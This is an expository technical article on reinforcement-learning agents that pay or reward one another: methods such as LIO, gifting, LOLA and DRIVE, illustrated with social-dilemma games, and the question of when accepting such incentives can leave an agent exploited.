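# Trust between AI agents that reward one another

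## What it means to let other agents set part of one's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent tries actions in an environment such as a game, a simulated road or a market, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought high numbers. Usually a designer fixes the rule that produces those numbers before training starts. In some systems with several agents, though, the agents can also reward one another, and each learns from the rewards it receives. Researchers built such systems because self-interested learners often fail to cooperate, and well-chosen rewards can get them to do so. But these rewards also let one agent shape another's later behavior, and the agent receiving them usually can't check whether the change benefits it.

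### How reward changes an agent

An agent acts by its policy, a function that takes in what the agent observes and gives out a probability for each available action. In all but the smallest problems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. The agent's target is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

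return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In policy gradient learning, a common method, the agent plays an episode from start to finish and computes the return that followed each action. It then changes its parameters to make each action more likely in proportion to that return, or less likely if the return was negative. Over thousands of episodes, the policy drifts towards actions that were followed by high returns. The calculation uses only the value of the return, so it makes no difference where the reward came from or why it was given.

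In classical multi-agent reinforcement learning the reward function belongs to the environment. As Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, a review of the field, points out, agents can then influence one another only indirectly, by what they do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, removed that restriction. Each of their agents has, besides its policy, an incentive function: a second network that takes in the agent's own observation and the actions of all the others, and gives out a payment for each of them. The reward from which an agent learns is then

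total reward = environment reward + sum of the incentives from all other agents

The environment reward is what the agent gets from the task itself. An incentive is a reward that one agent, the giver, sends to another, the recipient, to learn from. The incentive channel is the part of the system that adds incentives to the recipient's total reward. An agent can be both giver and recipient at once, as every agent is in most of the experiments.

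Incentives can also be negative. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, a 2026 paper on populations of players with fixed strategies, models both kinds. A social rewarder gives up some of its own payoff to raise another player's, while a social punisher gives up some to lower another's, so both lose and nobody receives anything. Yang and colleagues use only payments of zero or more in their experiments.

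### Two games that selfish learners lose

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when all do so. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that Yang and colleagues used, an agent's own reward is:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
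| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, so both do better by cooperating. But whatever its partner does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting: 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. A learner that follows its own return therefore becomes steadily less likely to cooperate, and two such learners end up with −2 each. Repeated play lets an agent answer defection with defection, which should help. Even so, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, machine learning researchers long struggled to devise algorithms that converged on anything but mutual defection.

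If one agent rewards the other with *c* for cooperating and *d* for defecting, the recipient's advantage from cooperating changes from −1 to *c* − *d* − 1. Yang and colleagues derive the recipient's update in closed form, and the recipient's probability of cooperating rises exactly when this advantage is positive. If defection earns no reward from the giver, any reward above 1 for cooperation is enough.

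The giver gains 2 when its partner cooperates, whether the giver itself cooperates (−1 instead of −3) or defects (0 instead of −2). Transferring between 1 and 2 of its reward in return for that cooperation therefore leaves both agents better off than mutual defection, even if the giver keeps defecting. If the giver defects and transfers 1.5, it ends with 0 − 1.5 and the recipient with −3 + 1.5, so each gets −1.5. If both agents cooperate and transfer the same amount to each other, the transfers cancel and each ends with −1.

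Yang and colleagues designed the Escape Room to make the need for payment starker. In the two-player version both agents begin in the middle of a room, with a lever on one side and a door on the other. An agent that leaves by the door collects 10, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls the lever, and pulling the lever costs 1. Going to the door while it is shut also costs 1. In a single step an agent's own reward is therefore:

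| | Other agent at the lever | Nobody else at the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pulls the lever | −1 | −1 |
| Agent stays put | 0 | 0 |
| Agent goes to the door | 10 | −1 |

The agents could earn 9 together. But in every case, pulling the lever earns an agent less than staying put, so neither has any reason to pull it based on its own reward.

Learning agents can score worse than if they had done nothing. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the plain policy-gradient agents either stayed where they were or went to the door, and their joint return was negative. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Chelărescu (2021), reports the same game with independent learners of a related type. Both went straight to the door and finished at −1 each. The thesis attributes this to early training, when the other agent was sometimes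 at the lever by chance. This explanation is plausible because, against a partner that picks each of the three actions equally often, going to the door yields 10 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. That averages about 2.7, far better than the 0 from staying put, so both agents learn to go to the door and neither is left at the lever.

A payment also fixes this game. Suppose the agent heading for the door pays 2 to the agent that pulls the lever. The lever agent then ends with 1 and the door agent with 8, and the total is still 9.

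The two games differ in whether an agent can gain from cooperation without rewards from other agents, and this matters for trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection even without these rewards, which only remove the temptation to defect. Without such a reward, the agent at the lever earns −1 for cooperating and 0 for doing nothing, so its entire gain comes from one other agent.

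### What a recipient takes on trust

Suppose the agent heading for the door sent its partner a message advising it to pull the lever, instead of sending a reward. The partner's policy would receive the message as another observation. The partner might follow the advice, receive −1 from the environment, and become less likely to follow such messages in future. It can use environment reward to judge whether the advice was bad.

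The recipient can't test a reward of 2 this way, because the reward is part of the return it would test against. The update makes the recipient more likely to pull the lever, and an ordinary learner has no second measure for judging whether that was a good idea. Unlike advice, which an agent can weigh before acting on it, a reward changes the agent that would do the weighing. The recipient has to trust the giver in the sense that it lets another agent's incentives change its learning without being able to check that this serves its own ends.

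The change is reversible in principle. The lever still carries a penalty of 1 after the incentives stop, so later updates push the recipient back towards staying put, provided it still tries staying put often enough for the difference to show. A designer could also give the recipient a second measure, such as a separate tally of environment reward, or the power to reject incentives. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recipients cannot reject incentives and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some, depending on how it judges the others' behaviour.

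They also left open the larger problem of how to prevent an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others, since each agent in their system still maximises its own reward. They suggested starting with research on reward tampering, which studies agents that interfere with the process producing their own reward.

The next year Chelărescu made this closing remark the subject of a review, arguing that letting other agents' judgement influence one's reward "necessitates trusting the judgement of others" and that most research on incentives had avoided the issue by assuming agents with identical or very similar policies. Chelărescu then asks what would happen if an agent competed with the rest of the group but could still reward its members as it saw fit.

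The complaint about similarity is mostly fair, since all agents in the main experiments of Yang and colleagues run the same implementation, each with its own parameters. In one of the exceptions, an incentive-giving agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a plain learner, and the plain learner came to cooperate while its partner defected. Neither agent was built to be hostile. The result was lopsided only because one agent could give rewards and the other couldn't.

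Such differences would be normal outside the laboratory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how systems of many agents can fail, argues that a remedy that requires all agents to use the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently. It adds that methods in which agents reward one another had so far worked only with fairly simple agents in fairly simple environments, and had not really carried over to agents built on language models. This work's evidence on trust therefore comes from small games, and mostly from agents that had little reason to distrust each other.

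Hammond and colleagues observe that an actor may be untrustworthy because of its strategic incentives or because it is incompetent. These are separate concerns for an agent that receives rewards from others, and a third is whether the rewards will continue.

A competent giver can judge which behaviour deserves reward and how much. Suppose two well-meaning agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each pay 2 for cooperation but, through some flaw in what they observe or have learned, also pay 1.5 for defection. The advantage of cooperating is then 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so both keep defecting. Their payments cancel and each stays at −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

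For programs of this kind, a giver's intentions are just the objective that its rewards to others serve. In the method of Yang and colleagues, that objective is the giver's own environment return minus a penalty for the rewards it gives, and it doesn't include the recipient's return. The recipient therefore benefits from the arrangement only when the giver can't get what it wants by giving less. Their interests can diverge even if the giver is neither malicious nor unusual. A giver with excellent judgement is then more dangerous to the recipient than a clumsy one, because it will learn sooner which rewards it can stop giving.

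The rewards may also stop. As Chelărescu's thesis stresses, an agent may change its policy in response to rewards that nobody has promised to continue, and a giver that loses reward by giving has a reason to stop once the recipient's behaviour has settled. In the Escape Room, stopping would immediately cut the reward of the agent at the lever from 1 to −1. The recipient lacks what Hammond and colleagues call a credible commitment. The giver would have to bind itself so that it could not go back on its word, or would lose by doing so, and the recipient would have to believe that the giver had bound itself.

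These problems are worth distinguishing because solving one may not solve the others. For example, a binding promise to give a reward of 2 for every pull of the lever protects the recipient from a giver that stops rewarding it, but not from one that mistakes which agent pulled the lever.

The giver also runs risks. It rewards behaviour that it has to observe or infer, and the recipient controls much of what the giver can see. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) examines a system that offers payments to steer agents towards sustainable choices and adapts its offers to its estimate of each agent's type. An agent that already prefers the sustainable option may still profit by imitating a type that gets better offers. Imitation can require the agent to choose against its own preferences, however, so it benefits only if the better offers outweigh that loss.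 In the Escape Room, an agent that would pull the lever for 1.1 could similarly hold out for 5. The giver would still gain, but only 5 instead of 8.9, and it might never learn that a smaller reward would have been enough.

An agent can also manipulate a group through both the incentives it sends and its own policy. *PIMbot* (2023), a study of simulated robots in social dilemmas, distinguishes these two methods and reports that they could either speed a group towards the best joint outcome or damage its performance.

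## How agents learn to pay one another

The simplest way to let one agent pay another is to add giving a reward to its available actions. The agent learns when to give as it learns everything else, from the returns that follow. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tested this in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples worth 1 each on a grid. New apples grow only where others remain nearby, so a patch that the agents strip stays bare for the rest of the episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Earlier work on Harvest found that learners first ruin the field by picking greedily, then recover once they shoot one another often enough to keep the number of pickers down.

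Lupu and Precup added a second beam, which splits a gift of 1 equally among the agents in its range. They compared three rules for who bears the cost:

| Rule | Cost of a gift to the giver | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1, taken from its own reward | None |
| Fixed budget | Nothing | 40 per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Nothing | 1 for every 2 apples it has picked |

Returns fell sharply between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 for agents under either budget rule and for agents that could not give gifts. Returns for the zero-sum agents dipped only briefly and reached their final level at about episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. All the groups ended with similar returns, so the gifts mainly affected the course of learning.

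Lupu and Precup attribute the success of zero-sum gifting mainly to agents learning to aim early, rather than to payment for restraint. During training, agents act at random part of the time, so a zero-sum agent sometimes gives by accident and loses 1 if anybody is in range. It can avoid the loss by shooting whoever stands in front of it. These agents therefore already knew how to aim when the field became overcrowded. For most of the period in which the other groups collapsed, they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, but hit more.

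Gifting also showed some sign of the intended effect. Lupu and Precup took agents saved at various stages of training, disabled both beams and let them pick apples. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, the zero-sum agents picked more carefully and sometimes left isolated apples alone, which Lupu and Precup attributed to gifts the agents had received for restraint. The effect wore off. In every group the rate of giving eventually fell to nearly zero, because an agent does best by accepting the others' gifts and spending its own time on apples. The study is therefore weak evidence that agents can learn to use a give-reward action to get others to cooperate.

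Yang and colleagues explain why agents can be expected to have trouble learning to reward one another. Suppose the agent heading for the door in the Escape Room can give its partner a reward of 2, at a loss of 2 to itself. The partner becomes more likely to pull the lever only after updating its policy, and the change usually takes many updates to become noticeable. But the giver's learning rule credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, so the gift counts only as a loss of 2. When the door later opens more often, the rule credits the gain to what the giver does in those later episodes.

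Such agents can still learn to cooperate by luck. Yang and colleagues let ordinary policy-gradient agents give one another fixed gifts of 2, 1.5 or 1.1, or, in another version, any amount up to 2. Only some runs solved the Escape Room. The researchers also tried a giver that keeps its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes and learns only from its own performance at the end. That giver improved slowly, and the method works only with two agents whose roles as giver and recipient are set beforehand.

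The difficulty matters less in games where learners tend to settle on the worse of several equilibria (outcomes that no agent can improve on by changing its behaviour alone). Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) studied such games in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*. In these games, a gift only has to move the group to the better equilibrium, where it can stay after the giving stops. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, has no better equilibrium to move to.

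Researchers still use gifting. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) uses the zero-sum and fixed-budget rules, but makes the gift a separate yes-or-no decision so that it doesn't use up the agent's move. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among the whole group, including itself, in shares that add up to 1, so the group's total reward stays the same. Each agent must find the right shares.

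### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), uses an incentive function to set payments instead of including them among the agent's actions. The giver trains this function by working out how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's next policy, and how that change would have affected the giver's own reward.

The parameters ηᵢ define the incentive function of the giver, *i*, and the parameters θⱼ define the policy of the recipient, *j*. Every payment lies between 0 and a fixed cap. Yang and colleagues set the cap at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at 2 in their other games, so that a payment could always outweigh what the recipient loses by cooperating.

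Each round of training begins with an episode in which the agents act and pay with their current parameters. The recipient then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update:

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) · Gₜ

Here πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that *j*'s policy gave to its action aₜ at step *t*, given its observation oₜ. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇log πⱼ makes that action more likely. Gₜ is the discounted sum of *j*'s total rewards from step *t* onward, and the learning rate β sets the size of the update. Since Gₜ includes the incentives, the new parameters θ̂ⱼ depend on ηᵢ, and this is the only way the giver influences the recipient.

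Next, all the agents play a second episode with their updated policies, which shows the giver how the changed recipient behaves. The giver adjusts ηᵢ to increase

Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r̂ᵢᵉⁿᵛ ] − α Σₜ γᵗ · (sum of the payments *i* made at step *t*)

The first term is the giver's expected environment return in the second episode. The second is a charge for the payments it made in the first episode, with a weight α that the designer chooses. To see how the return depends on the payments, the giver applies the chain rule:

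∂(return of *i*)/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ · ∂(return of *i*)/∂θ̂ⱼ

The factor ∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ is the effect of a change in the incentive function on the recipient's update. The giver computes it by differentiating the update equation above. The factor ∂(return of *i*)/∂θ̂ⱼ is the effect of a change in the recipient's policy on the giver's environment return, which the giver estimates from the second episode. The sum runs over all recipients. Every agent then keeps its new parameters, and the next round begins.

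Suppose the recipient in the Escape Room pulled the lever in the first episode and received 1.2 for it. A larger payment would have raised Gₜ and moved the policy further towards the lever. In the second episode, the giver did well when the recipient pulled the lever. Both factors therefore point in the same direction, and the payment for pulling goes up. A payment for staying put would have moved the recipient away from the lever, so that payment goes down. The calculation includes the effect of a payment on whether the recipient opens the door later, so the giver doesn't have to discover that link by chance.

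The objective Jᵢ does not include the recipient's own return. It depends on the recipient only through θ̂ⱼ, a set of numbers that payments can change. Jᵢ also leaves out the incentives that *i* receives, but *i*'s policy accounts for those. When a higher payment would no longer change what the recipient does, the gradient contains only the cost of paying, which pushes payments down.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the giver's update can be written out in full. It raises *c*, the payment for cooperation, and lowers *d*, the payment for defection, by the same amount, which is proportional to the gain of 2 that the giver gets when its partner cooperates. So *c* − *d* eventually passes the threshold of 1, and Yang and colleagues conclude that two LIO agents always end in mutual cooperation.

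But the proof leaves out the cost of paying, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments they also set α to 0. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, object that such agents create reward out of nothing, so they can promise more than cooperation is worth to them. Sun and colleagues deduct every payment from the giver's reward and derive the update again. With the payoffs used here, the change in *c* is proportional to

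2a/(1 − γ) − θ

where *a* is the rate at which agents update their policies and θ is the partner's probability of cooperating. The first term is what the giver gains because a higher payment moves the partner's next update. The second is the price, since the giver pays *c* whenever the partner cooperates. If *a* is 0.001 and γ is 0.99, the first term is 0.2, and the giver cuts its payment whenever the partner cooperates more than a fifth of the time.

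For general payoffs, two agents that start out identical reach lasting cooperation if *a*(R − S)/(1 − γ) is at least 1, where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating alone. Otherwise their probability of cooperating does not settle at 1. In the example, *a* has to be at least 0.005. Cooperation therefore depends on how fast the agents learn as well as on what they stand to gain. A giver that looks only one update ahead sees little benefit in rewarding a slow learner, even if the slow learner would eventually learn to cooperate.

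In the other LIO experiments the givers do bear a cost, but it can be tiny. In Cleanup, the largest of the games, α is 0.0001, so a payment at the cap of 2 lowers the giver's objective by 0.0002, in a game where an apple is worth 1. Yang and colleagues found α hard to set. If it is too large, payments shrink to zero before either side has time to learn what they do, and if it is zero, givers may make payments that serve no purpose. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper wanted to see incentives and joint returns for a range of values of α, and suspected that the agents would divide the work less clearly if α were smaller. Yang and colleagues list a better way of handling the cost among the open problems.

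LIO also requires the giver to know a lot about the recipient. In its basic form, the giver knows the recipient's exact parameters. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which the giver instead watches the recipient's actions, fits a model of its policy to them, and differentiates through a simulated update of that model. This version also solved the two- and three-player Escape Room, but more slowly. The giver still needs to know what the recipient observes, what rewards it gets from the environment, and that it learns by reinforcement. The recipient can receive rewards without knowing anything about the giver, so it has no such knowledge to use in defending itself.

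### Shaping a partner by actions alone

The idea of learning through somebody else's learning is older than LIO. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced it as a method known as LOLA, which belongs to what researchers call opponent shaping: choosing one's behaviour for its effect on how another agent learns. An ordinary learner improves its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats the other agent's parameters θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent improves

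V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the update it expects the other agent to make next. That update depends on how the first agent behaves, so θ₁ affects the outcome twice, directly and through what the other learns from it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts, LOLA agents arrive at tit-for-tat. They very probably cooperate when the other cooperates and defect when it defects.

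A LOLA agent can influence its partner only through its own moves. To discourage defection, it has to defect itself, which lowers its own reward. This is a serious handicap in the Escape Room, because under the game's rules no move by the agent at the door makes pulling the lever worthwhile for the other agent. A LIO agent can reward its partner for pulling the lever and walk to the door in the same step.

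LOLA predicts the other agent's update before it happens, whereas LIO measures the update's effect afterward, in a new episode. Yang and colleagues tested whether the new episode matters by building a LIO agent that reuses the first episode for both the update and the measurement. Its results varied more and were worse for the giver, and it gave larger rewards than it needed to.

The researchers also gave LOLA agents give-reward actions, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on which agents could give rewards. These agents solved the Escape Room in only some runs. In a version where only one agent can ever use the door, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs.

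Another weakness of LOLA is that it assumes the other agent is a naive learner, which follows its own reward and does no shaping itself. When two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt in turn. This can push the pair away from outcomes where they should have settled. Several later methods try to fix this or other defects of LOLA. Those that *LOQA* (2024) lists include COLA itself, which makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and a blend of LOLA and a more stable variant, with strong guarantees of convergence.

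LIO's update rule similarly assumes that recipients adjust their behaviour to whatever total reward they get. A recipient that chose its behaviour to drive up future payments would violate this assumption, and none of the LIO experiments included one.

### What the paying agents achieved

Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Escape Room. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents came close to a joint return of −2 per round, the total when both cooperate. LOLA did about as well, so this game gives little reason to prefer payments.

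The methods differ more clearly in the Escape Room. With two players, LIO agents came near the best possible joint return of 9. In the three-player game two agents have to pull the lever, which leaves 10 − 2 = 8 for the group, and LIO agents came near that too. They also solved a five-player game in which three have to pull. The agents learned in training which of them would go to the door and which to the lever. By the end, other agents were rewarding those at the lever for pulling it and giving them next to nothing for anything else. In the plot for the three-player game, however, the NeurIPS reviewer who asked about α noticed that the agent that ended up at the door had received about as much in rewards for pulling the lever as the agents that stayed there.

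Cleanup is a much harder test. The game comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), which classes it as a public goods dilemma, where someone has to give something up to provide what everybody shares. The game's grid has an orchard on one side and a river that fills with waste on the other. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts above that level, so there are no apples until some agent clears waste from the river with a cleaning beam. An agent earns 1 for each apple it picks but nothing for cleaning, and while it is at the river it is too far away to pick the apples that its work produces.

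Yang and colleagues sharpened the dilemma by fixing the direction agents face, so that none could clean while standing among the apples. They also removed the beam that agents in the original could use to knock one another out. The map measured 7 by 7 squares, or 10 by 10 in a harder version. Agents saw it as an image and had 50 steps per episode.

On the smaller map, one of two LIO agents became a full-time cleaner, while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they earned considerably more than ordinary learners, whether or not those learners could reward each other, and approached the level of a centrally trained system that maximised the joint reward directly. Ordinary learners did discover cleaning, but then both left the river and competed for the apples. LIO also beat inequity-averse agents, which are designed with a penalty for earning more than others.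 On the larger map, too, the picker rewarded the cleaner and not the other way round.

The Cleanup results rest on 5 runs per method, and the arrangement was not always stable. In one run, an agent that had been cleaning steadily stopped for a while at around episode 30,000, which Yang and colleagues attribute to payments for the wrong actions. The harvester later paid even for shots that missed the waste. The result is still notable because no agent was trying to maximise the group's reward, and paying for clean water served the payer's own interest.

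### When the stakes change

In these experiments, someone had to choose a payment size that fit the size of the rewards. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the payments no longer fit. They multiply or shift all rewards in a game during training, as might happen when a sensor wears out or demand in a market grows. The dilemma stays the same, because each agent still gains by defecting, but both are worse off if both defect.

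LIO cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its usual payoffs but does worse when Altmann and colleagues rescale them, because its learned incentive function is tied to the old scale. A hard limit on how much an agent can give can also hinder cooperation. If every payoff were ten times as large, an agent would gain 10 by defecting, and a giver limited to 3 could not offset that gain. Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times with four patterns of change. LIO held up in a four-player coin-collecting game, but its cooperation dropped significantly in the other games.

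Their alternative, DRIVE, has no incentive function to learn. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour answers with the difference between its own average reward and the reported one, and the two agents' rewards shift by that difference in opposite directions. If one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting and the other keeps cooperating, they earn 0 and −3, and the exchange swaps these rewards. Cooperation is then better whatever the partner does. It earns −1 instead of −3 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if the partner defects. When the stakes grow, the difference grows with them. In its inventors' own tests, DRIVE kept up cooperation under all four patterns, apart from short dips when rewards came close to zero. It requires agents to report their rewards truthfully.

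### One leader, many followers

A different line of work gives up the idea that everybody pays everybody. One agent, the leader, offers payments to a number of followers, which then do whatever is best for them. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a ride-sharing platform that adjusts its offers to get passengers to book earlier. Each follower solves its own problem, and no follower affects another, but the leader's reward depends on what all of them do together. The leader's problem is to

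maximise V(π₁, …, πₙ) − w·C(x), where each πᵢ is the best policy for follower *i* when it is paid xᵢ

Here V is the leader's expected return from the followers' policies, and xᵢ lists what follower *i* gets for each action in each situation. C(x) is the cost of the payments, and *w* is the weight on that cost. Mathematicians call such a problem bilevel because one optimisation sits inside another. LIO is also bilevel, as Yang and colleagues point out, but a LIO giver looks ahead to the recipient's next update, while Wei and colleagues' leader looks ahead to the policy the follower finally settles on.

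Finding good payments is hard because the followers' best policies can change sharply when a payment changes slightly, and a follower may have several best policies at once. Wei and colleagues replace the requirement that every follower behave optimally with an inequality under which the followers' combined value, given the policies the leader has in mind, must be at least the best they could get. They then improve payments and policies together in small steps. The effect of a payment on a follower's value is proportional to how often the follower earns it by taking the rewarded action in the relevant situation.

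They prove that the procedure converges, which Yang and colleagues could prove for LIO only in repeated games as simple as the Prisoner's Dilemma. After K steps of size ξ, the remaining error is of order √ξ + 1/√(ξK). The first term doesn't shrink with more steps, so greater accuracy requires both smaller steps and more of them. The procedure converges only to a stationary point, where no small change in payments or policies helps the leader further.

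A stationary point can be a poor outcome for the leader. In an example by Wei and colleagues, one follower will change its destination for a payment of 1 and another for a payment of 2. The leader gets 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do. The leader does best by paying only the cheaper follower, which yields 5 − 1 = 4. But paying nobody, which yields 0, is also stationary, because a payment slightly above zero costs the leader something without changing either follower's destination.

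Their experiment shows the same thing. Two robots cross a grid of 6 by 6 squares and earn 10 for reaching a main goal or 8 for a lesser one, while the leader wants both at the lesser goals. All runs began with payments of 2 to each robot and differed only in the policies from which the calculation started:

| Policies at the start | Final payments | Leader's result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's best response to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
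| Policies that maximise the leader's return | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to reach a lesser goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The leader did well only when the calculation started from the behaviour the leader wanted. The top row is closest to the case of a leader who meets robots already pursuing their own goals, and there the payments achieved almost nothing. So a proof of convergence does not guarantee that an agent will learn to pay well.

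Both this work and a related paper on control systems make convenient assumptions about the followers. In *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026), the leader offers a payment that depends on the current state of the system, and the follower picks whatever is best for it at that moment, without considering how its choice affects later payments. A follower that looked ahead would make the leader's task harder, and the paper leaves that case as an extension. The followers in Wei and colleagues' work do plan ahead, but when two policies are equally good for them, they choose the one the leader prefers. The leader can therefore pay just enough to make a follower indifferent. In the example with two destinations, the follower that changes course for a payment of 1 ends up with exactly what it would have earned without the offer.

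## When accepting payment leaves an agent worse off

The natural baseline for judging whether a recipient loses is its outside option, the return it would get by ignoring all incentives and learning from the environment alone. An agent is exploited if taking part in the incentive channel leaves it with a lower total return than this. The definition also covers givers, since a giver can end up with less than if no agent had paid another.

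### Why a payment should not hurt

Hold the behaviour of all other agents fixed. Write E(π) for the environment return that a recipient gets from a policy π, and I(π) for the incentives that the same policy brings in. Let π₀ be the policy with the highest environment return, so that the outside option is E(π₀), and let π₁ be the policy with the highest total. Then

E(π₁) + I(π₁) ≥ E(π₀) + I(π₀) ≥ E(π₀)

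The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher total than π₁, and the second because incentives are never negative. So the recipient can't fall below its outside option. At worst, it carries on as before and keeps any incentives it receives. In the Escape Room, an agent that could get an incentive of 2 for pulling the lever can still stay put and get 0. If it pulls the lever, it does so because that leaves it with 1.

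The argument is short, but it needs five things to be true, and recipients come to harm where one of them isn't.

The incentives have to be worth something to the recipient or to whoever it works for. Otherwise only E(π₁) counts, and that can't exceed E(π₀).

The payments also have to be zero or more. Suppose a giver fines an agent 2 for doing anything except pulling the lever. Pulling is then the agent's best choice, but it leaves the agent at −1 instead of the 0 it would have had without the fine.

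The rule that sets the incentives has to stay the same. If it changes after the recipient has settled on π₁, the recipient is still following the best policy for the old total, which may not be the best for the new one.

Accepting payment is guaranteed not to leave an agent worse off only if other agents behave as they would have without the incentives. Suppose an outsider pays each of two agents 2 for an action that costs the agent taking it 1 and the other agent 3. Each agent gains 1 by accepting, whatever the other does. But if both accept, each ends with 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, when each would have had 0 without the outsider. The payments create a social dilemma even though they are positive and reliably made.

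Finally, the recipient has to find π₁. If it is still adjusting, or has stopped trying alternatives, it may follow a policy that isn't the best under either the old rewards or the new ones.

### Incentives that are safe because they change nothing

One kind of extra reward can't mislead a recipient about which policy is best. Give every state *s* of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add a bonus whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*:

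F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last, because the potentials in between cancel. If all episodes start in the same state and the potential is zero wherever they end, the bonuses change the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues published this method, called potential-based reward shaping, for a single agent in 1999. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the proof to several agents with different interests. In that setting, the bonuses neither remove nor create Nash equilibria.

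In the Escape Room, the lever could have a potential of 2 and everywhere else a potential of 0. With no discounting, an agent would gain 2 on reaching the lever and lose 2 on leaving it or when the episode ended, so the bonus would add nothing to its total reward. The bonus may help the agent discover the lever sooner, which is the sort of problem the method was meant for, but pulling the lever still carries a penalty of 1, so the agent does better by staying put.

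The same proof also shows that any bonus without this form changes the equilibria of some game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma by replacing each agent's reward with the sum of both agents' rewards. With the payoffs used here, each agent then gets −2 if both cooperate, −3 if only one does and −4 if neither does. Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, but the agents are playing a different game. The guarantee for several agents requires potentials that depend on the state and not on other agents' actions, whereas LIO's incentive functions respond to those actions.

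No incentive can leave the best choice unchanged in every game and also get agents out of a social dilemma. To make cooperation worthwhile where it wasn't, a giver must be able to change which behaviour is best for the recipient, and it can use that ability equally well to make changes the recipient would not want. A reward of 2 for pulling the lever affects a learner in the same way as a reward of 2 for standing in a corner.

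### A cooperator paid by a defector

Yang and colleagues measured a joint return near −3 when a plain learner cooperated and a LIO agent defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The environment gives the cooperator −3 and the defector 0, so this total does not include incentive payments. Counting only environment reward, the plain learner had the worst result in the game.

Its total also includes what its partner paid it. Against a defector, it gets −3 plus the payment for cooperating, so only a payment above 1 beats the −2 for defecting. Whether the recipient did badly depends on the size of the payment and on the comparison:

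| Payment for cooperating | Recipient's total | Compared with mutual defection (−2) | Compared with mutual cooperation (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 better | 0.8 worse |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 better | 0.5 worse |
| 2 | −1 | 1 better | Equal |
| 3 | 0 | 2 better | 1 better |

Two plain learners end in mutual defection, so the recipient's outside option is −2. Any payment large enough to make a recipient that optimises fully cooperate also lifts it above −2, as the derivation requires, so by that measure there is no exploitation. Two LIO agents would have reached mutual cooperation, with −1 each. Measured against that baseline, the recipient loses whenever the payment is between 1 and 2. This is a reasonable complaint about how the two agents divide the gains from cooperation, although the recipient would not have got −1 by refusing the payments.

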